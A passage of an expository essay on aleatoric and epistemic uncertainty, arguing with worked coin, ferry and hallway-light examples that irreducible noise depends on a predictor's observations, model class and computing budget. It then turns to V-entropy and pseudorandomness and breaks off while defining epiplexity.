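# Is irreducible noise relative to the predictor? Aleatoric uncertainty, growing capability and machine caution

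## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the argument that the line between them moves

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome before seeing it, such as tomorrow's rain, the right label for an image or the load on a bridge. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers usually split it into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from what the predictor does not know. Aleatoric uncertainty (engineers write "aleatory"), from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, is the part that the predictor treats as noise it cannot remove. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that nearly one new preprint a day mentioned the two kinds in its title or abstract in 2024.

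A single coin toss can show both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter asks a listener for the probability that a coin will come up heads, and the listener answers 50–50. Spiegelhalter then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat the same number. Before the toss, their uncertainty was aleatoric because it concerned a future they could not know. After the toss, no randomness is left, and their uncertainty is epistemic because they lack a fact that Spiegelhalter knows and that they could learn by looking at the coin.

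The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not matter to an agent (here, any person or machine that predicts and then acts) that has to bet at once, since the odds are the same either way. It matters when the agent can decline to answer, wait, or find out more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look up the word in a dictionary.

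### Measuring uncertainty

The basic quantity is the probability of an outcome y given an observation x. It is the chance that x and y occur together, divided by the chance that x occurs at all:

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

If dark clouds appear on 100 mornings and rain follows on 70 of them, the probability of rain given dark clouds is about 0.7. An agent's conditioning variables are the features it observes before it predicts, in this case the clouds.

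Two numbers are in common use for how uncertain such a distribution leaves the agent. Entropy, measured in bits, is

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Variance is the expected squared distance of the outcome from its average. With heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, the fair coin has a variance of 0.25 and the 90% coin 0.09.

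The choice between variance and entropy as measures of uncertainty has a basis in decision theory. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) draws on older work in that field to show that each is the lowest loss an agent can expect under its own beliefs. If the agent must predict a single number and its loss is the square of its error, its best guess is the average, and the loss it still expects is the variance. If it must state probabilities and its loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, its best policy is to state the probabilities it holds, and the loss it still expects is the entropy. On this account, uncertainty is the loss an agent expects when it makes its best choice. The agent's actual losses will differ from the ones it expects if its beliefs are wrong.

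An agent also cannot use just any rule for turning observations into predictions. It chooses from a model class, the set of predictors open to it: all straight lines, say, or all neural networks of a given design. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate the predictor that the agent has actually learned from its data, the best predictor in its model class, and the best possible predictor of all. For each observation x, the best possible predictor f makes the guess with the lowest expected loss:

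f(x) = the guess ŷ that minimises E[ loss(Y, ŷ) | x ]

where E stands for an average weighted by probability. More data brings the learned predictor closer to the best one in the class. If the class is too narrow, the best one in it still falls short of f, and the error that this shortfall leaves is model bias. (Researchers disagree about whether model bias belongs with the noise or with the ignorance, a dispute that a later section takes up.) Even f makes mistakes wherever the same x can precede different outcomes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call that last source of error aleatoric and the two shortfalls epistemic.

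### The standard decomposition

In practice nobody can look up f, so researchers estimate the split from inside the model. Write θ for the parameters, the numbers that pick out one predictor from the model class, and D for the data so far. Instead of settling on one θ, the agent keeps a probability for each, given D. Its total predictive uncertainty then splits exactly into two terms:

H(Y | x, D) = E[ H(Y | x, θ) ] + I(Y; θ | x, D)

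The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the values of θ that the agent finds plausible. The second term is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, or how much the agent's uncertainty about the outcome would fall, on average, if it learned the true θ.

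Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the formula "total equals aleatoric plus epistemic" to work by Yarin Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017, which built on earlier research into how to choose experiments. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2018), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues applied the formula to neural networks with probability distributions over their weights.

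Three coins show what the formula adds to a plain forecast. The agent knows that the first coin is fair. It knows nothing about the bias of the second, and treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The third has either two heads or two tails, and the agent cannot tell which.

| Coin | Forecast for heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
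| Fair, and the agent knows it | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 1/2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecast and the total are the same in every row. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that averaging over the possible coins hides the difference between the fair coin and the unknown one. Tossing the coins reveals how they differ. A single toss of the trick coin removes the whole bit. Repeated tosses of the unknown coin gradually remove its 0.28 bits and leave the entropy of its true bias. The fair coin's one bit remains however often the agent tosses it.

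The same split works for variance, through a rule known as the law of total variance. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give it as the framework-neutral version:

Var(Y | x, D) = E[ Var(Y | x, θ) ] + Var( E[Y | x, θ] )

The first term is again the noise that remains once θ is fixed, and the second is the spread in the average prediction as θ varies. For the coin of unknown bias, the total of 1/4 is made up of 1/6 from noise and 1/12 from not knowing the bias.

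Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can help in choosing additional training data. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three small problems. One version of their model selected data where its epistemic uncertainty was highest, and the other selected data where its total uncertainty was highest. After 150 rounds, the first version predicted new cases clearly better on two of the problems and about equally well on the third. Selecting by total uncertainty can waste selections on areas that are merely noisy.

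Bickford Smith and colleagues point out, however, that with limited data the first term is only the agent's current estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off. There is also evidence that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are hard to separate in working systems. The ICLR post reports a study by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods, in which the two estimates ranked cases in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. These problems don't affect the definitions, but they are a reason to be careful with any claim that a machine has measured its own noise.

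### What "irreducible" means

Textbooks and surveys usually distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by whether they can be reduced. Epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data", in the words of Kendall and Gal. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) calls this the field's most-cited definition. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that can't be reduced. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which a language model can't predict with better than 50% accuracy however much context or training data it has.

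That definition has a weaker and a stronger reading, and writers often shift between them. On the weaker reading, more data *of the same kind* does not help. This is true of a fair coin, where a million recorded tosses make the next one no easier to predict. On the stronger reading, no further information of any kind would help, though even the textbook account makes an exception. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that nothing can reduce the uncertainty of a coin flip "except Laplace's demon", the imaginary intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle and can calculate what follows. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, puts "irreducible" in quotation marks because measuring additional features can lower the aleatoric part, as the next section describes.

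In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) discuss the distinction in structural safety, where an analyst has to decide which uncertainties are worth spending money on. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. The label therefore records a particular modeller's judgement about the prospects for reduction, and the same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another.

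Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still considered the labels useful. Sorting uncertainties this way shows an engineer which ones could shrink. It also helps the engineer account for the fact that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. For example, if nobody knows the true strength of a batch of steel and the batch turns out to be weak, every beam made from it is weak. An engineer who treats that uncertainty as independent noise will miss the link. This mistake is apparently still common. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers often mix the two kinds in their calculations, although the theory for keeping them apart is well understood.

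Machine-learning researchers have since taken up the engineers' view. Haußmann and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that the modeller treats as irreducible within a chosen framework, and note that a die roll is random only for a model that does not track the die's microscopic state. They make an exception for quantum physics, which a later section discusses. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, make a similar point about a coin toss. Someone who learns the coin's full physical state can predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that was aleatoric becomes epistemic. In their view, the boundary between the two depends on which experiments are available.

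Irreducible uncertainty can be relative in two senses. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define it by whether the modeller foresees a way to reduce it, but a way may exist that nobody has thought of. It can also be defined as the uncertainty that a given agent could not in fact reduce with the means it has. This amount varies from agent to agent, but once the agent's means are fixed, it is definite and does not depend on anyone's opinion. The argument that follows uses "irreducible" in this second sense.

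### The argument in four premises

The argument starts from this relativity and ends with a claim about how machines will behave.

1. What counts as irreducible for an agent is fixed by what it observes, its model class, its computing budget and its sources of data.
2. Growing capability widens these.
3. Some of what was noise for the weaker agent is therefore learnable structure for the stronger one, and the stronger agent learns it.
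4. Caution that was set by the amount of noise then shrinks.

In this argument, "capability" means only richer observations, a wider model class, more computation or more ways to gather data. "Caution" means the safety margin an agent keeps, or the stake it holds back, because it is uncertain.

Suppose a machine bets on coin tosses at slightly favourable odds. It sees only past tosses, which don't help it predict the next one, so it faces one bit of entropy on every toss and stakes a small part of its funds. Its owners then give it a camera that films the coin leaving the thumb, and enough computing power to predict the result before the coin lands. If it can now call nine tosses in ten correctly, whether the coin lands heads or tails, the entropy it faces drops from 1 bit to 0.47. The machine bets more because some of the noise that limited its stake is gone, even though the coin, the odds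 and its attitude to risk haven't changed.

Some designers build systems in which noise directly restrains action. Depeweg and colleagues trained control policies (rules by which a machine chooses its actions) to minimise expected cost plus a penalty for risk, with separate weights for epistemic and aleatoric risk. They call the effect of the aleatoric weight "noise aversion" because it steers the policy towards situations where the cost varies little between runs. If the policy's model can later predict some of that variation, the penalty falls even though the weight is unchanged.

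The argument matters because noise had looked like a lasting basis for machine caution. Caution based on ignorance weakens as a machine in use collects relevant data, because the epistemic term in the decomposition shrinks towards zero and any safety margin tied to it shrinks too. More data of the same kind does not reduce the aleatoric term, so a machine that held back because the world was noisy would, it seemed, still hold back after a million more examples. But this holds only while the observation x and the model class stay fixed and D alone grows. If the agent gains a new sensor or a wider model class, the aleatoric term can fall too.

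## Noise depends on what the agent observes

Suppose a ferry sails on 60% of days, and past sailings don't help to predict the next one. A passenger who knows only that figure faces noise, because keeping longer records won't improve the forecast beyond a 60% chance each morning. Then the passenger starts to read the harbour's wind gauge before leaving home. On the calmer half of days the ferry sails 95% of the time, and on the windier half 25%, which averages to the same 60%. The passenger can now predict much of what used to look random, even though nothing about the ferry or the weather has changed.

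We therefore can't say how noisy the ferry is until we specify what the predictor can see. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) builds this into its definition of aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome Y among cases that share the observation x. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly defines an outcome as random if it is random "according to human knowledge".

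### The law of total variance

The passenger's gain follows from a short piece of algebra. Score a sailing as 1 and a cancellation as 0, and write Z for the gauge reading. Let m be the average outcome given only the old observations x (here 0.6), and m(Z) the average once the reading is known as well (0.95 or 0.25). The error of the old forecast on any day is then the sum of two parts:

Y − m = (Y − m(Z)) + (m(Z) − m)

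Now square both sides and average over all days. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because m(Z) − m is the same on all days with a given reading, and on those days Y − m(Z) averages to zero by the definition of m(Z). Only the two squares remain, and they give the law of total variance:

Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | x, Z) | x ] + Var( E[Y | x, Z] | x )

The first term on the right is the average noise left when the agent knows Z. The second is the part that Z explains. The previous section used the same law with unknown model parameters in place of Z.

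| What the passenger knows | Share of days | Chance of sailing | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gauge reading | all | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.971 |
| Gauge shows calm | half | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.286 |
| Gauge shows wind | half | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.811 |
| Average with the gauge | all | 0.60 | 0.1175 | 0.549 |

With the gauge, the variance falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.1175. The two new forecasts lie 0.35 above and 0.35 below the old one, so the explained part is 0.35², or 0.1225, and the two parts add up to the original 0.24. (A later section works out how much more an agent would bet after such a change.)

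Whether the 0.1225 counts as noise depends on the observer. For the passenger without a gauge, it is noise, since more days of records won't reduce it. Gruber and colleagues point out that for someone with the fuller model, it is a bias caused by leaving out Z, and so belongs with epistemic uncertainty. They take this as a reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

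The new information can also be a better version of an old measurement. Gruber and colleagues apply the same law to this case, using the example of a sharp image and a blurred copy. Suppose the harbour's gauge is old and is wrong on one day in five. The passenger's forecasts are then 0.81 and 0.39 instead of 0.95 and 0.25, and the remaining variance averages 0.196. Repairing the gauge reduces it to 0.1175. If the gauge were wrong half the time, the variance would stay at 0.24, as if there were no gauge.

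### The same rule for entropy

There is an even shorter argument for entropy. As the previous section explained, entropy is the lowest log loss that an agent can expect when it states probabilities. A passenger with a gauge is free to ignore it and state 0.6 every day, at an average loss of 0.971 bits. The best use of the gauge can't be worse than ignoring it. So conditioning on a further variable never raises entropy on average:

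H(Y | x, Z) ≤ H(Y | x)

Here the left side is an average over the possible values of Z. The gap between the two sides is the mutual information between Y and Z, given x:

I(Y; Z | x) = E[ Σ p(y | x, Z) log₂ ( p(y | x, Z) / p(y | x) ) ]

This is the extra loss from stating the old probability when the new reading justifies a different one. Stating 0.6 adds 0.480 bits to the passenger's loss on calm days and 0.364 bits on windy ones. The average is 0.422 bits, which equals the fall from 0.971 to 0.549. The average extra loss is zero only if the reading never changes the forecast.

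Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, prove this rule for whole types of data, such as images or blood tests, and illustrate it with hospital records. They trained neural networks to tell eight diseases apart, first from basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, then with 40 laboratory variables added, and then with 50 more from microbiological cultures. Which tests helped most depended on the disease. For *E. coli* infection, recall (the share of patients with the disease whom the model identified) rose from 0% to 2% with the laboratory tests and to 40% with the cultures. For end-stage renal disease, it rose from 1% to 65% with the laboratory tests, and the cultures added nothing (64%). Much still remained unpredictable, as the best accuracy across the eight diseases was only about 50%.

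Not every figure improved when the laboratory tests were added. Recall for hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood) fell from 77% to 66%. This doesn't contradict the rule, which is about entropy, not recall. A model with little information can also get high recall for one disease by guessing it often, and that may have happened here.

### A fall on average, not in every case

In the ferry example, entropy falls on both calm and windy days, which makes the rule look stronger than it is. Suppose a ferry on a more sheltered route sails on 90% of days. A tide table shows the passenger which days have deep enough water. The ferry always sails on those days, which make up 80% of the total, and has a 50% chance of sailing on the others. Without the table, the entropy is 0.469 bits every day. With it, the entropy is zero on 80% of days and one bit on the other 20%, for an average of 0.2 bits.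 The table lowers the passenger's average uncertainty but more than doubles it on one day in five.

*JUCAL* gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot flat on sale for $10 million. A model given only the size and price will predict with near certainty that it won't sell. Adding that the flat is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the predicted chance of a sale closer to one half. The extra feature rightly makes the prediction less certain, because the earlier confidence came from grouping the penthouse with ordinary flats.

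Gruber and colleagues show that there is always some value of the new feature at which the variance is no higher than before, but that there can be others at which it is higher. An agent that lacks the feature will then state ranges that are too wide for some cases and too narrow for others, even if they are right on average. They also describe a feature that doesn't move the average outcome at all and affects only the spread. The identity of the person who recorded each measurement could be like this, if some people are more careful than others. Such a feature explains none of the variance, and ordinary training would probably pass over it because it doesn't improve the best guess. Yet it tells the agent which cases to trust. (This can't happen with a yes-or-no outcome, where a single probability fixes both the average and the variance.)

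This distinction matters for the argument about caution because an agent that sets its safety margin case by case will sometimes be more careful with a new sensor than without it, as on the tide-dependent days. The mathematics supports a claim only about the average over cases.

### Richer observations need more data

So far the passenger has known the true probabilities. A real agent has to learn them, and extra features can make that harder. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two classes of points. The classes overlap when plotted along a single feature, and a point in the overlap could belong to either. Adding a second feature separates them completely and removes the aleatoric uncertainty. (*Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the reverse example, in which two well-separated classes start to overlap when some features, such as part of an image, are removed.) But Hüllermeier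 and Waegeman add that a model is harder to fit in a space with more dimensions and needs more data. They therefore expect that added features will generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

The size of the second effect depends on how useful the features are. If the passenger estimates a chance p from n independent days, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n. With 100 days of records and no gauge, that is 0.0024. With the gauge, the passenger estimates two chances from about 50 days each, and the average error is 0.1175/50, or 0.00235. The two errors are almost equal because lower noise within each group makes up for having fewer days.

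A useless feature increases the error without reducing the noise. If the passenger splits the days by whether the date is odd or even, the error doubles to 0.0048 and the noise stays at 0.24. Five useless yes-or-no features would produce 32 groups of about three days each and an error of about 0.077, so the passenger would predict worse despite observing more. The rule that extra information never hurts on average assumes that the agent knows what the information means, or at least when to ignore it.

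*JUCAL* includes a table of what each kind of improvement should do to the two uncertainties, which in slightly adapted form looks like this:

| Change | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More observations | falls | no effect |
| Better prior assumptions | falls | no effect |
| More features per observation | usually rises | falls, or stays the same if the features are uninformative |
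| Less noise in the data | falls | falls strongly |

These are expected effects on average. The last row covers changes such as more careful labelling, which also makes the underlying pattern easier to learn. The "no effect" in the first row holds by definition. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point in a table that crosses the aleatoric–epistemic distinction with physicists' division between statistical and systematic uncertainty. They leave the "statistical aleatoric" cell empty because statistical uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows and noise does not.

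The evidence for the third row comes mainly from house prices. *CLEAR* (Azizi and colleagues, 2025) predicted sale prices in the Ames Housing dataset and gave each prediction a range meant to contain the true price 90% of the time. The ranges averaged $95,177 wide with two features per house and $55,910 with all 80. They contained the true price about equally often (89% and 88% of the time), so overconfidence alone does not explain the narrower ranges.

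Azizi and colleagues also estimated how much of each range was epistemic and how much was aleatoric. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric was 0.03 with two features and 7.72 with all 80. With all 80 features, the ratio rose to 14.09 when they trained on half of the data and to 250.5 when they trained on a fifth. Their method adds the two parts to get the range, so if the first two ratios hold for the average range, the aleatoric part fell from roughly $92,000 with two features to $6,000 with all 80, while the epistemic part rose from roughly $3,000 to $49,000.

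The change is in the direction Hüllermeier and Waegeman predicted, but the exact split is less trustworthy than the total. The split depends on two weights that the method tunes to make the ranges fit, and in the run with the least data, one of these weights reached the upper limit of Azizi and colleagues' search. The experiment also used only one dataset. *JUCAL* cites it as a demonstration that more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and calls for many more such experiments.

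Even so, the Ames result shows why total uncertainty can be a poor guide to how the noise changed. An agent with a new sensor may remain quite uncertain for a while, but more of its uncertainty is now the kind that further examples will remove. Earthquake engineers have similarly turned some of the noise in their models into reducible uncertainty by adding terms for individual sites, as a later section describes.

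### Does a new feature only change the question?

One objection is that none of this reduces any uncertainty, because Var(Y | x) and Var(Y | x, Z) are different quantities and learning Z doesn't change the first. For anyone without a gauge, the variance of whether the ferry sails is still 0.24. On this view, the passenger has swapped a hard question ("Will the ferry sail?") for an easier one ("Will the ferry sail, given that the wind is low?"). *JUCAL* itself describes adding features as reformulating the problem. It treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible while the set of inputs is fixed, as in a prediction contest where every entrant gets the same columns of data.

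*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) discusses the objection for chatbots, which can gather information by asking. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user hasn't mentioned, so the chatbot is uncertain until it asks and the user answers. One could say the uncertainty was aleatoric at the moment of the first message, and that its reduction is a "paradoxical illusion" because the later prediction starts from a different input. One could equally say the uncertainty was reducible all along, since the chatbot could ask.

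Kirchhof and colleagues chose a chatbot because it removes one version of the objection. Adding a column to a table changes the space of possible inputs, which could explain a change in the uncertainties. A chatbot's input space, all strings of text up to some length, stays the same throughout the conversation. They also assume that the question and the true distribution of answers stay the same, so the only change is in how much of the conversation the chatbot has seen. They conclude that the two labels lose their meaning in such settings.

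A less drastic conclusion is that the labels need to specify an agent and a time. The objection is right that no conditional variance has changed, but an agent can't choose which variance it is judged by. The passenger wants to know whether the ferry will sail this morning, and that event is the same with or without a gauge. Over the same hundred mornings, a passenger who forecasts with the gauge can expect about half the squared error of one who forecasts without it. If uncertainty is the loss an agent expects from its best choice, then the passenger's uncertainty about the ferry has fallen, even though a statistician would write the two situations with different symbols.

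This reply works only if the information arrives in time. A passenger who reads the gauge after buying a nonrefundable ticket will understand the cancellation better but will lose the same money. So the features that count for an agent are those it has when it must commit. A variable that someone records later, or that the agent lacks the resources to measure, doesn't reduce the noise it faces.

The objection does show how much the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how observations are counted. *JUCAL* gives the example of hospital patients whose condition staff measure repeatedly. If each patient counts as one observation, more frequent measurements are extra features, and the uncertainty they remove was aleatoric. If each measurement counts as an observation, the same uncertainty was epistemic, even though the measurements and forecasts are identical.

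Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, asks whether the choice of features is part of the choice of model. If it is, and if the universe is deterministic, then there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and everything that looks like noise comes from a poor choice of features. But Dewolf adds that nobody can measure the state of every object in the universe. Any features an agent can use are a coarse summary of the world and leave some uncertainty.

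## Noise depends on what the agent can represent and compute

A hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Anyone who sees both switches has all the information needed to predict the light, but whether they can predict it depends on the rules they can use. In the previous section, the noise fell because the agent observed more, whereas here only the predictor changes.

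Write A and B for the switches, with 1 for up, and Y for the light, with 1 for on. Y is then the exclusive-or of A and B, which equals 1 when exactly one of them does. A common way to predict a yes-or-no outcome is an additive logistic model. It works with log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of "on" divided by the chance of "off") and gives each input a fixed weight:

s(A, B) = c + uA + vB

The weight u moves the forecast by the same amount whether switch B is up or down. But raising switch A turns the light on if B is down and off if B is up, so no fixed weight is right for both positions of B.

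The best additive forecast is 50% in all four cases. For any choice of c, u and v, s(0,0) + s(1,1) and s(0,1) + s(1,0) both equal 2c + u + v. The light is off in cases (0,0) and (1,1) and on in the other two, so the log-odds that the model gives the correct outcome average exactly zero over the four cases. Log loss is a convex function of these log-odds (its curve bends upwards), so the average loss can't be lower than one bit, the loss at log-odds of zero (a 50% forecast).

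Now add an interaction term, wAB, which takes effect only when both switches are up. With c = −5, u = v = 10 and w = −20, the forecasts are almost perfect:

| Switch A | Switch B | Light | Best additive forecast for "on" | Forecast with the interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | on | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0 | on | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | off | 0.5 | 0.007 |

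The average loss is now 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The outcome has one bit of noise for the additive model and none for the model with the interaction term, although both take the same two switches as input.

The value of a new observation also depends on what the agent can represent. An agent that sees only one switch has one bit of uncertainty about the light. Seeing the second switch removes the whole bit if the agent can represent how the switches interact, but removes nothing if its model is additive.

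An additive agent can't discover its mistake from its own uncertainty estimates. After many examples, every set of weights it still finds plausible gives a forecast near 50%. The standard decomposition then gives an epistemic part near zero and an aleatoric part near one bit, just as it would for a fair coin. *JUCAL* makes the same point about ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same task. If all the models are linear and the problem is not, their predictions will agree and their shared error will be counted as aleatoric.

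### Does model bias count as noise?

The additive model's one bit is model bias, because even the best additive model falls short. Kirchhof and colleagues review a long-running dispute about whether to call such error irreducible, using the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Both sides accept that more data will not eliminate the line's errors.

One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains with the best model in the chosen class, because no amount of data removes that model's errors. Some of its supporters start from the axiom that all epistemic uncertainty should vanish as the sample grows without limit. Model bias doesn't vanish, so they conclude that it can't be epistemic. The other school reserves "aleatoric" for variation in the outcome that no model could predict from the same input. It regards a straight line's bias as epistemic, because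 someone could reduce it by replacing the line with a curve.

Researchers still used both conventions in 2026. A paper on forecasting wind power, *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), labels the bias term aleatoric. Haußmann and colleagues instead class it as systematic epistemic uncertainty, which persists even with infinite data until someone corrects the modelling assumptions.

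Each convention has a drawback. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who label model bias aleatoric may conclude that it isn't worth trying to reduce, and so miss a better model. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses epistemic uncertainty to choose which past experiences a machine should learn from again. It notes that if model bias counts as epistemic and the model class is fixed, epistemic uncertainty never falls to zero, although it is by definition supposed to be reducible. One could subtract the bias as a separate quantity, but it is hard to measure.

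*JUCAL* argues that the inconsistency disappears once researchers choose a sufficiently expressive class of models. For the hallway light, adding one more term to the model is enough. But there are probably sequences, described below, for which no model that a machine could feasibly run is expressive enough.

The argument about caution depends less on the label than on the estimate the agent acts on. If an additive agent holds back because of one bit of apparent noise, it will stop holding back when it gains the interaction term, whichever school is right. However, model bias doesn't always appear in the agent's estimate. The wind-power paper treats bias as a third term, separate from the two its method calculates, and does not try to estimate it. The paper warns that a model of the wrong form can be unreliable without its uncertainty estimate being high. For example, a straight-line model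 with a preset noise level will output that level however badly the line fits. A better model class would make an agent with such a preset level more accurate but no less cautious.

### V-entropy

One way to avoid the dispute over labels is to state the class of predictors as part of the measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this with V-entropy. They start from a family V of predictors, each of which takes an observation X and returns probabilities for the outcome Y. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach, or come arbitrarily close to:

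H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y | X) ]

"Inf" stands for this greatest lower bound. The family must also let the agent ignore X, which many models can do by setting some weights to zero. Given both switches, the hallway light has a V-entropy of one bit for the additive family and zero for the family with the interaction term.

V-entropy can't rise when the family of predictors grows. If a larger family U contains every predictor in V, the lowest loss in U is at most the lowest loss in V.

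If the family includes every possible predictor, V-entropy becomes ordinary Shannon entropy, the quantity that earlier sections called simply entropy. To see why, write p for the true probabilities. The expected loss of any predictor f is

E[ −log₂ f(Y | X) ] = H(Y | X) + E[ Σ p(y | X) log₂ ( p(y | X) / f(y | X) ) ]

The last term is the extra loss from stating f when p is true. It is never negative, and it is zero when f equals p. An unrestricted family contains p, so its lowest loss is H(Y | X). For a restricted family, V-entropy exceeds Shannon entropy by the smallest extra loss any member can achieve. This excess is the model bias in bits. In the hallway light example, the Shannon entropy is zero and the additive model's bias is one bit.

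Variance is also a special case of V-entropy. Suppose an agent must forecast with a bell curve of fixed width and can choose only where to centre it. Xu and colleagues show that, for a suitable width, the agent's V-entropy equals the variance of the outcome plus a constant. The two measures of uncertainty from the first section therefore correspond to agents with different predictors.

Calculation can reduce V-entropy without any new observation. If someone computes A × B and gives it to the additive agent as a third input, its uncertainty about the light falls from one bit to zero, although the product contains nothing that wasn't already in A and B. In Shannon's theory this can't happen, because processing data never adds information about anything else. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. An agent with unlimited computing power could recover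 the opponent's plans from them, so by Shannon's measure the messages are already highly informative. For any real reader they become useful only after decryption. (A later section describes historical ciphers that people decoded with the help of AI models.)

V-entropy describes the best predictor in the family, but an agent still has to find it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. One part of the bound shrinks as the square root of the number of examples grows, and another grows with the flexibility of the family. An agent with a very flexible family and little data may overfit and predict worse than one with a simpler family. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add that V-entropy can limit how long a predictor takes to run but not how long it takes to find one, so the best predictor in the family might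 be one that nobody could train.

### Randomness as passing a class of tests

Limits on computation also change what it means for a sequence to be random. A fair coin is equally likely to produce 1111111111 and 1001011100, yet the first looks much less random. Shannon entropy doesn't capture this difference because it is a property of the process that generates the sequences, not of any one sequence.

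Mathematicians first tried to define a random sequence as an infinite one that passes every statistical test, such as having ones in half of its places in the long run. The definition failed because every sequence fails some test. For any sequence y, there is the test of being different from y. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf solved the problem by admitting only tests that a computer program can carry out. Finzi and colleagues review two equivalent ways to state this definition. No gambler can make a profit by exploiting the sequence, and no program can compress its opening stretches by more than a fixed amount:

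K(x₁ … xₙ) ≥ n − c for every n

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the first n bits, and c is a constant. The binary digits of π fail this standard because a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. The output of any random-number program without an outside source of randomness also fails.

Cryptographers restrict the tests further. They ask only that a sequence pass every test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This is a common, if rough, definition of a feasible computation. A pseudorandom generator G takes a seed of k random bits and stretches it to n bits. It qualifies as a pseudorandom generator if, for every polynomial-time test D,

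| Pr[ D accepts G(seed) ] − Pr[ D accepts n fair coin tosses ] | ≤ ε(k)

where ε(k) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of k. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed that this is equivalent to a statement about prediction: no polynomial-time algorithm that has seen the earlier bits can guess the next one noticeably better than a coin toss.

The same output can thus be random for one class of observers and predictable for another. JAX, a machine learning library, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone with the key can compute the whole list, but if the cipher is secure, the numbers are in practice as unpredictable as coin tosses to everyone else.

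### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use this idea to separate noise from structure for an observer with a fixed computing budget. Imagine sending a dataset X to someone by first sending a program that predicts the data and then sending whatever the program failed to predict. Write |P| for the length of program P in bits and T for the time it may take to run. The best program is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

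P* = the program within time T that minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The two parts of the message then give the two measures:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

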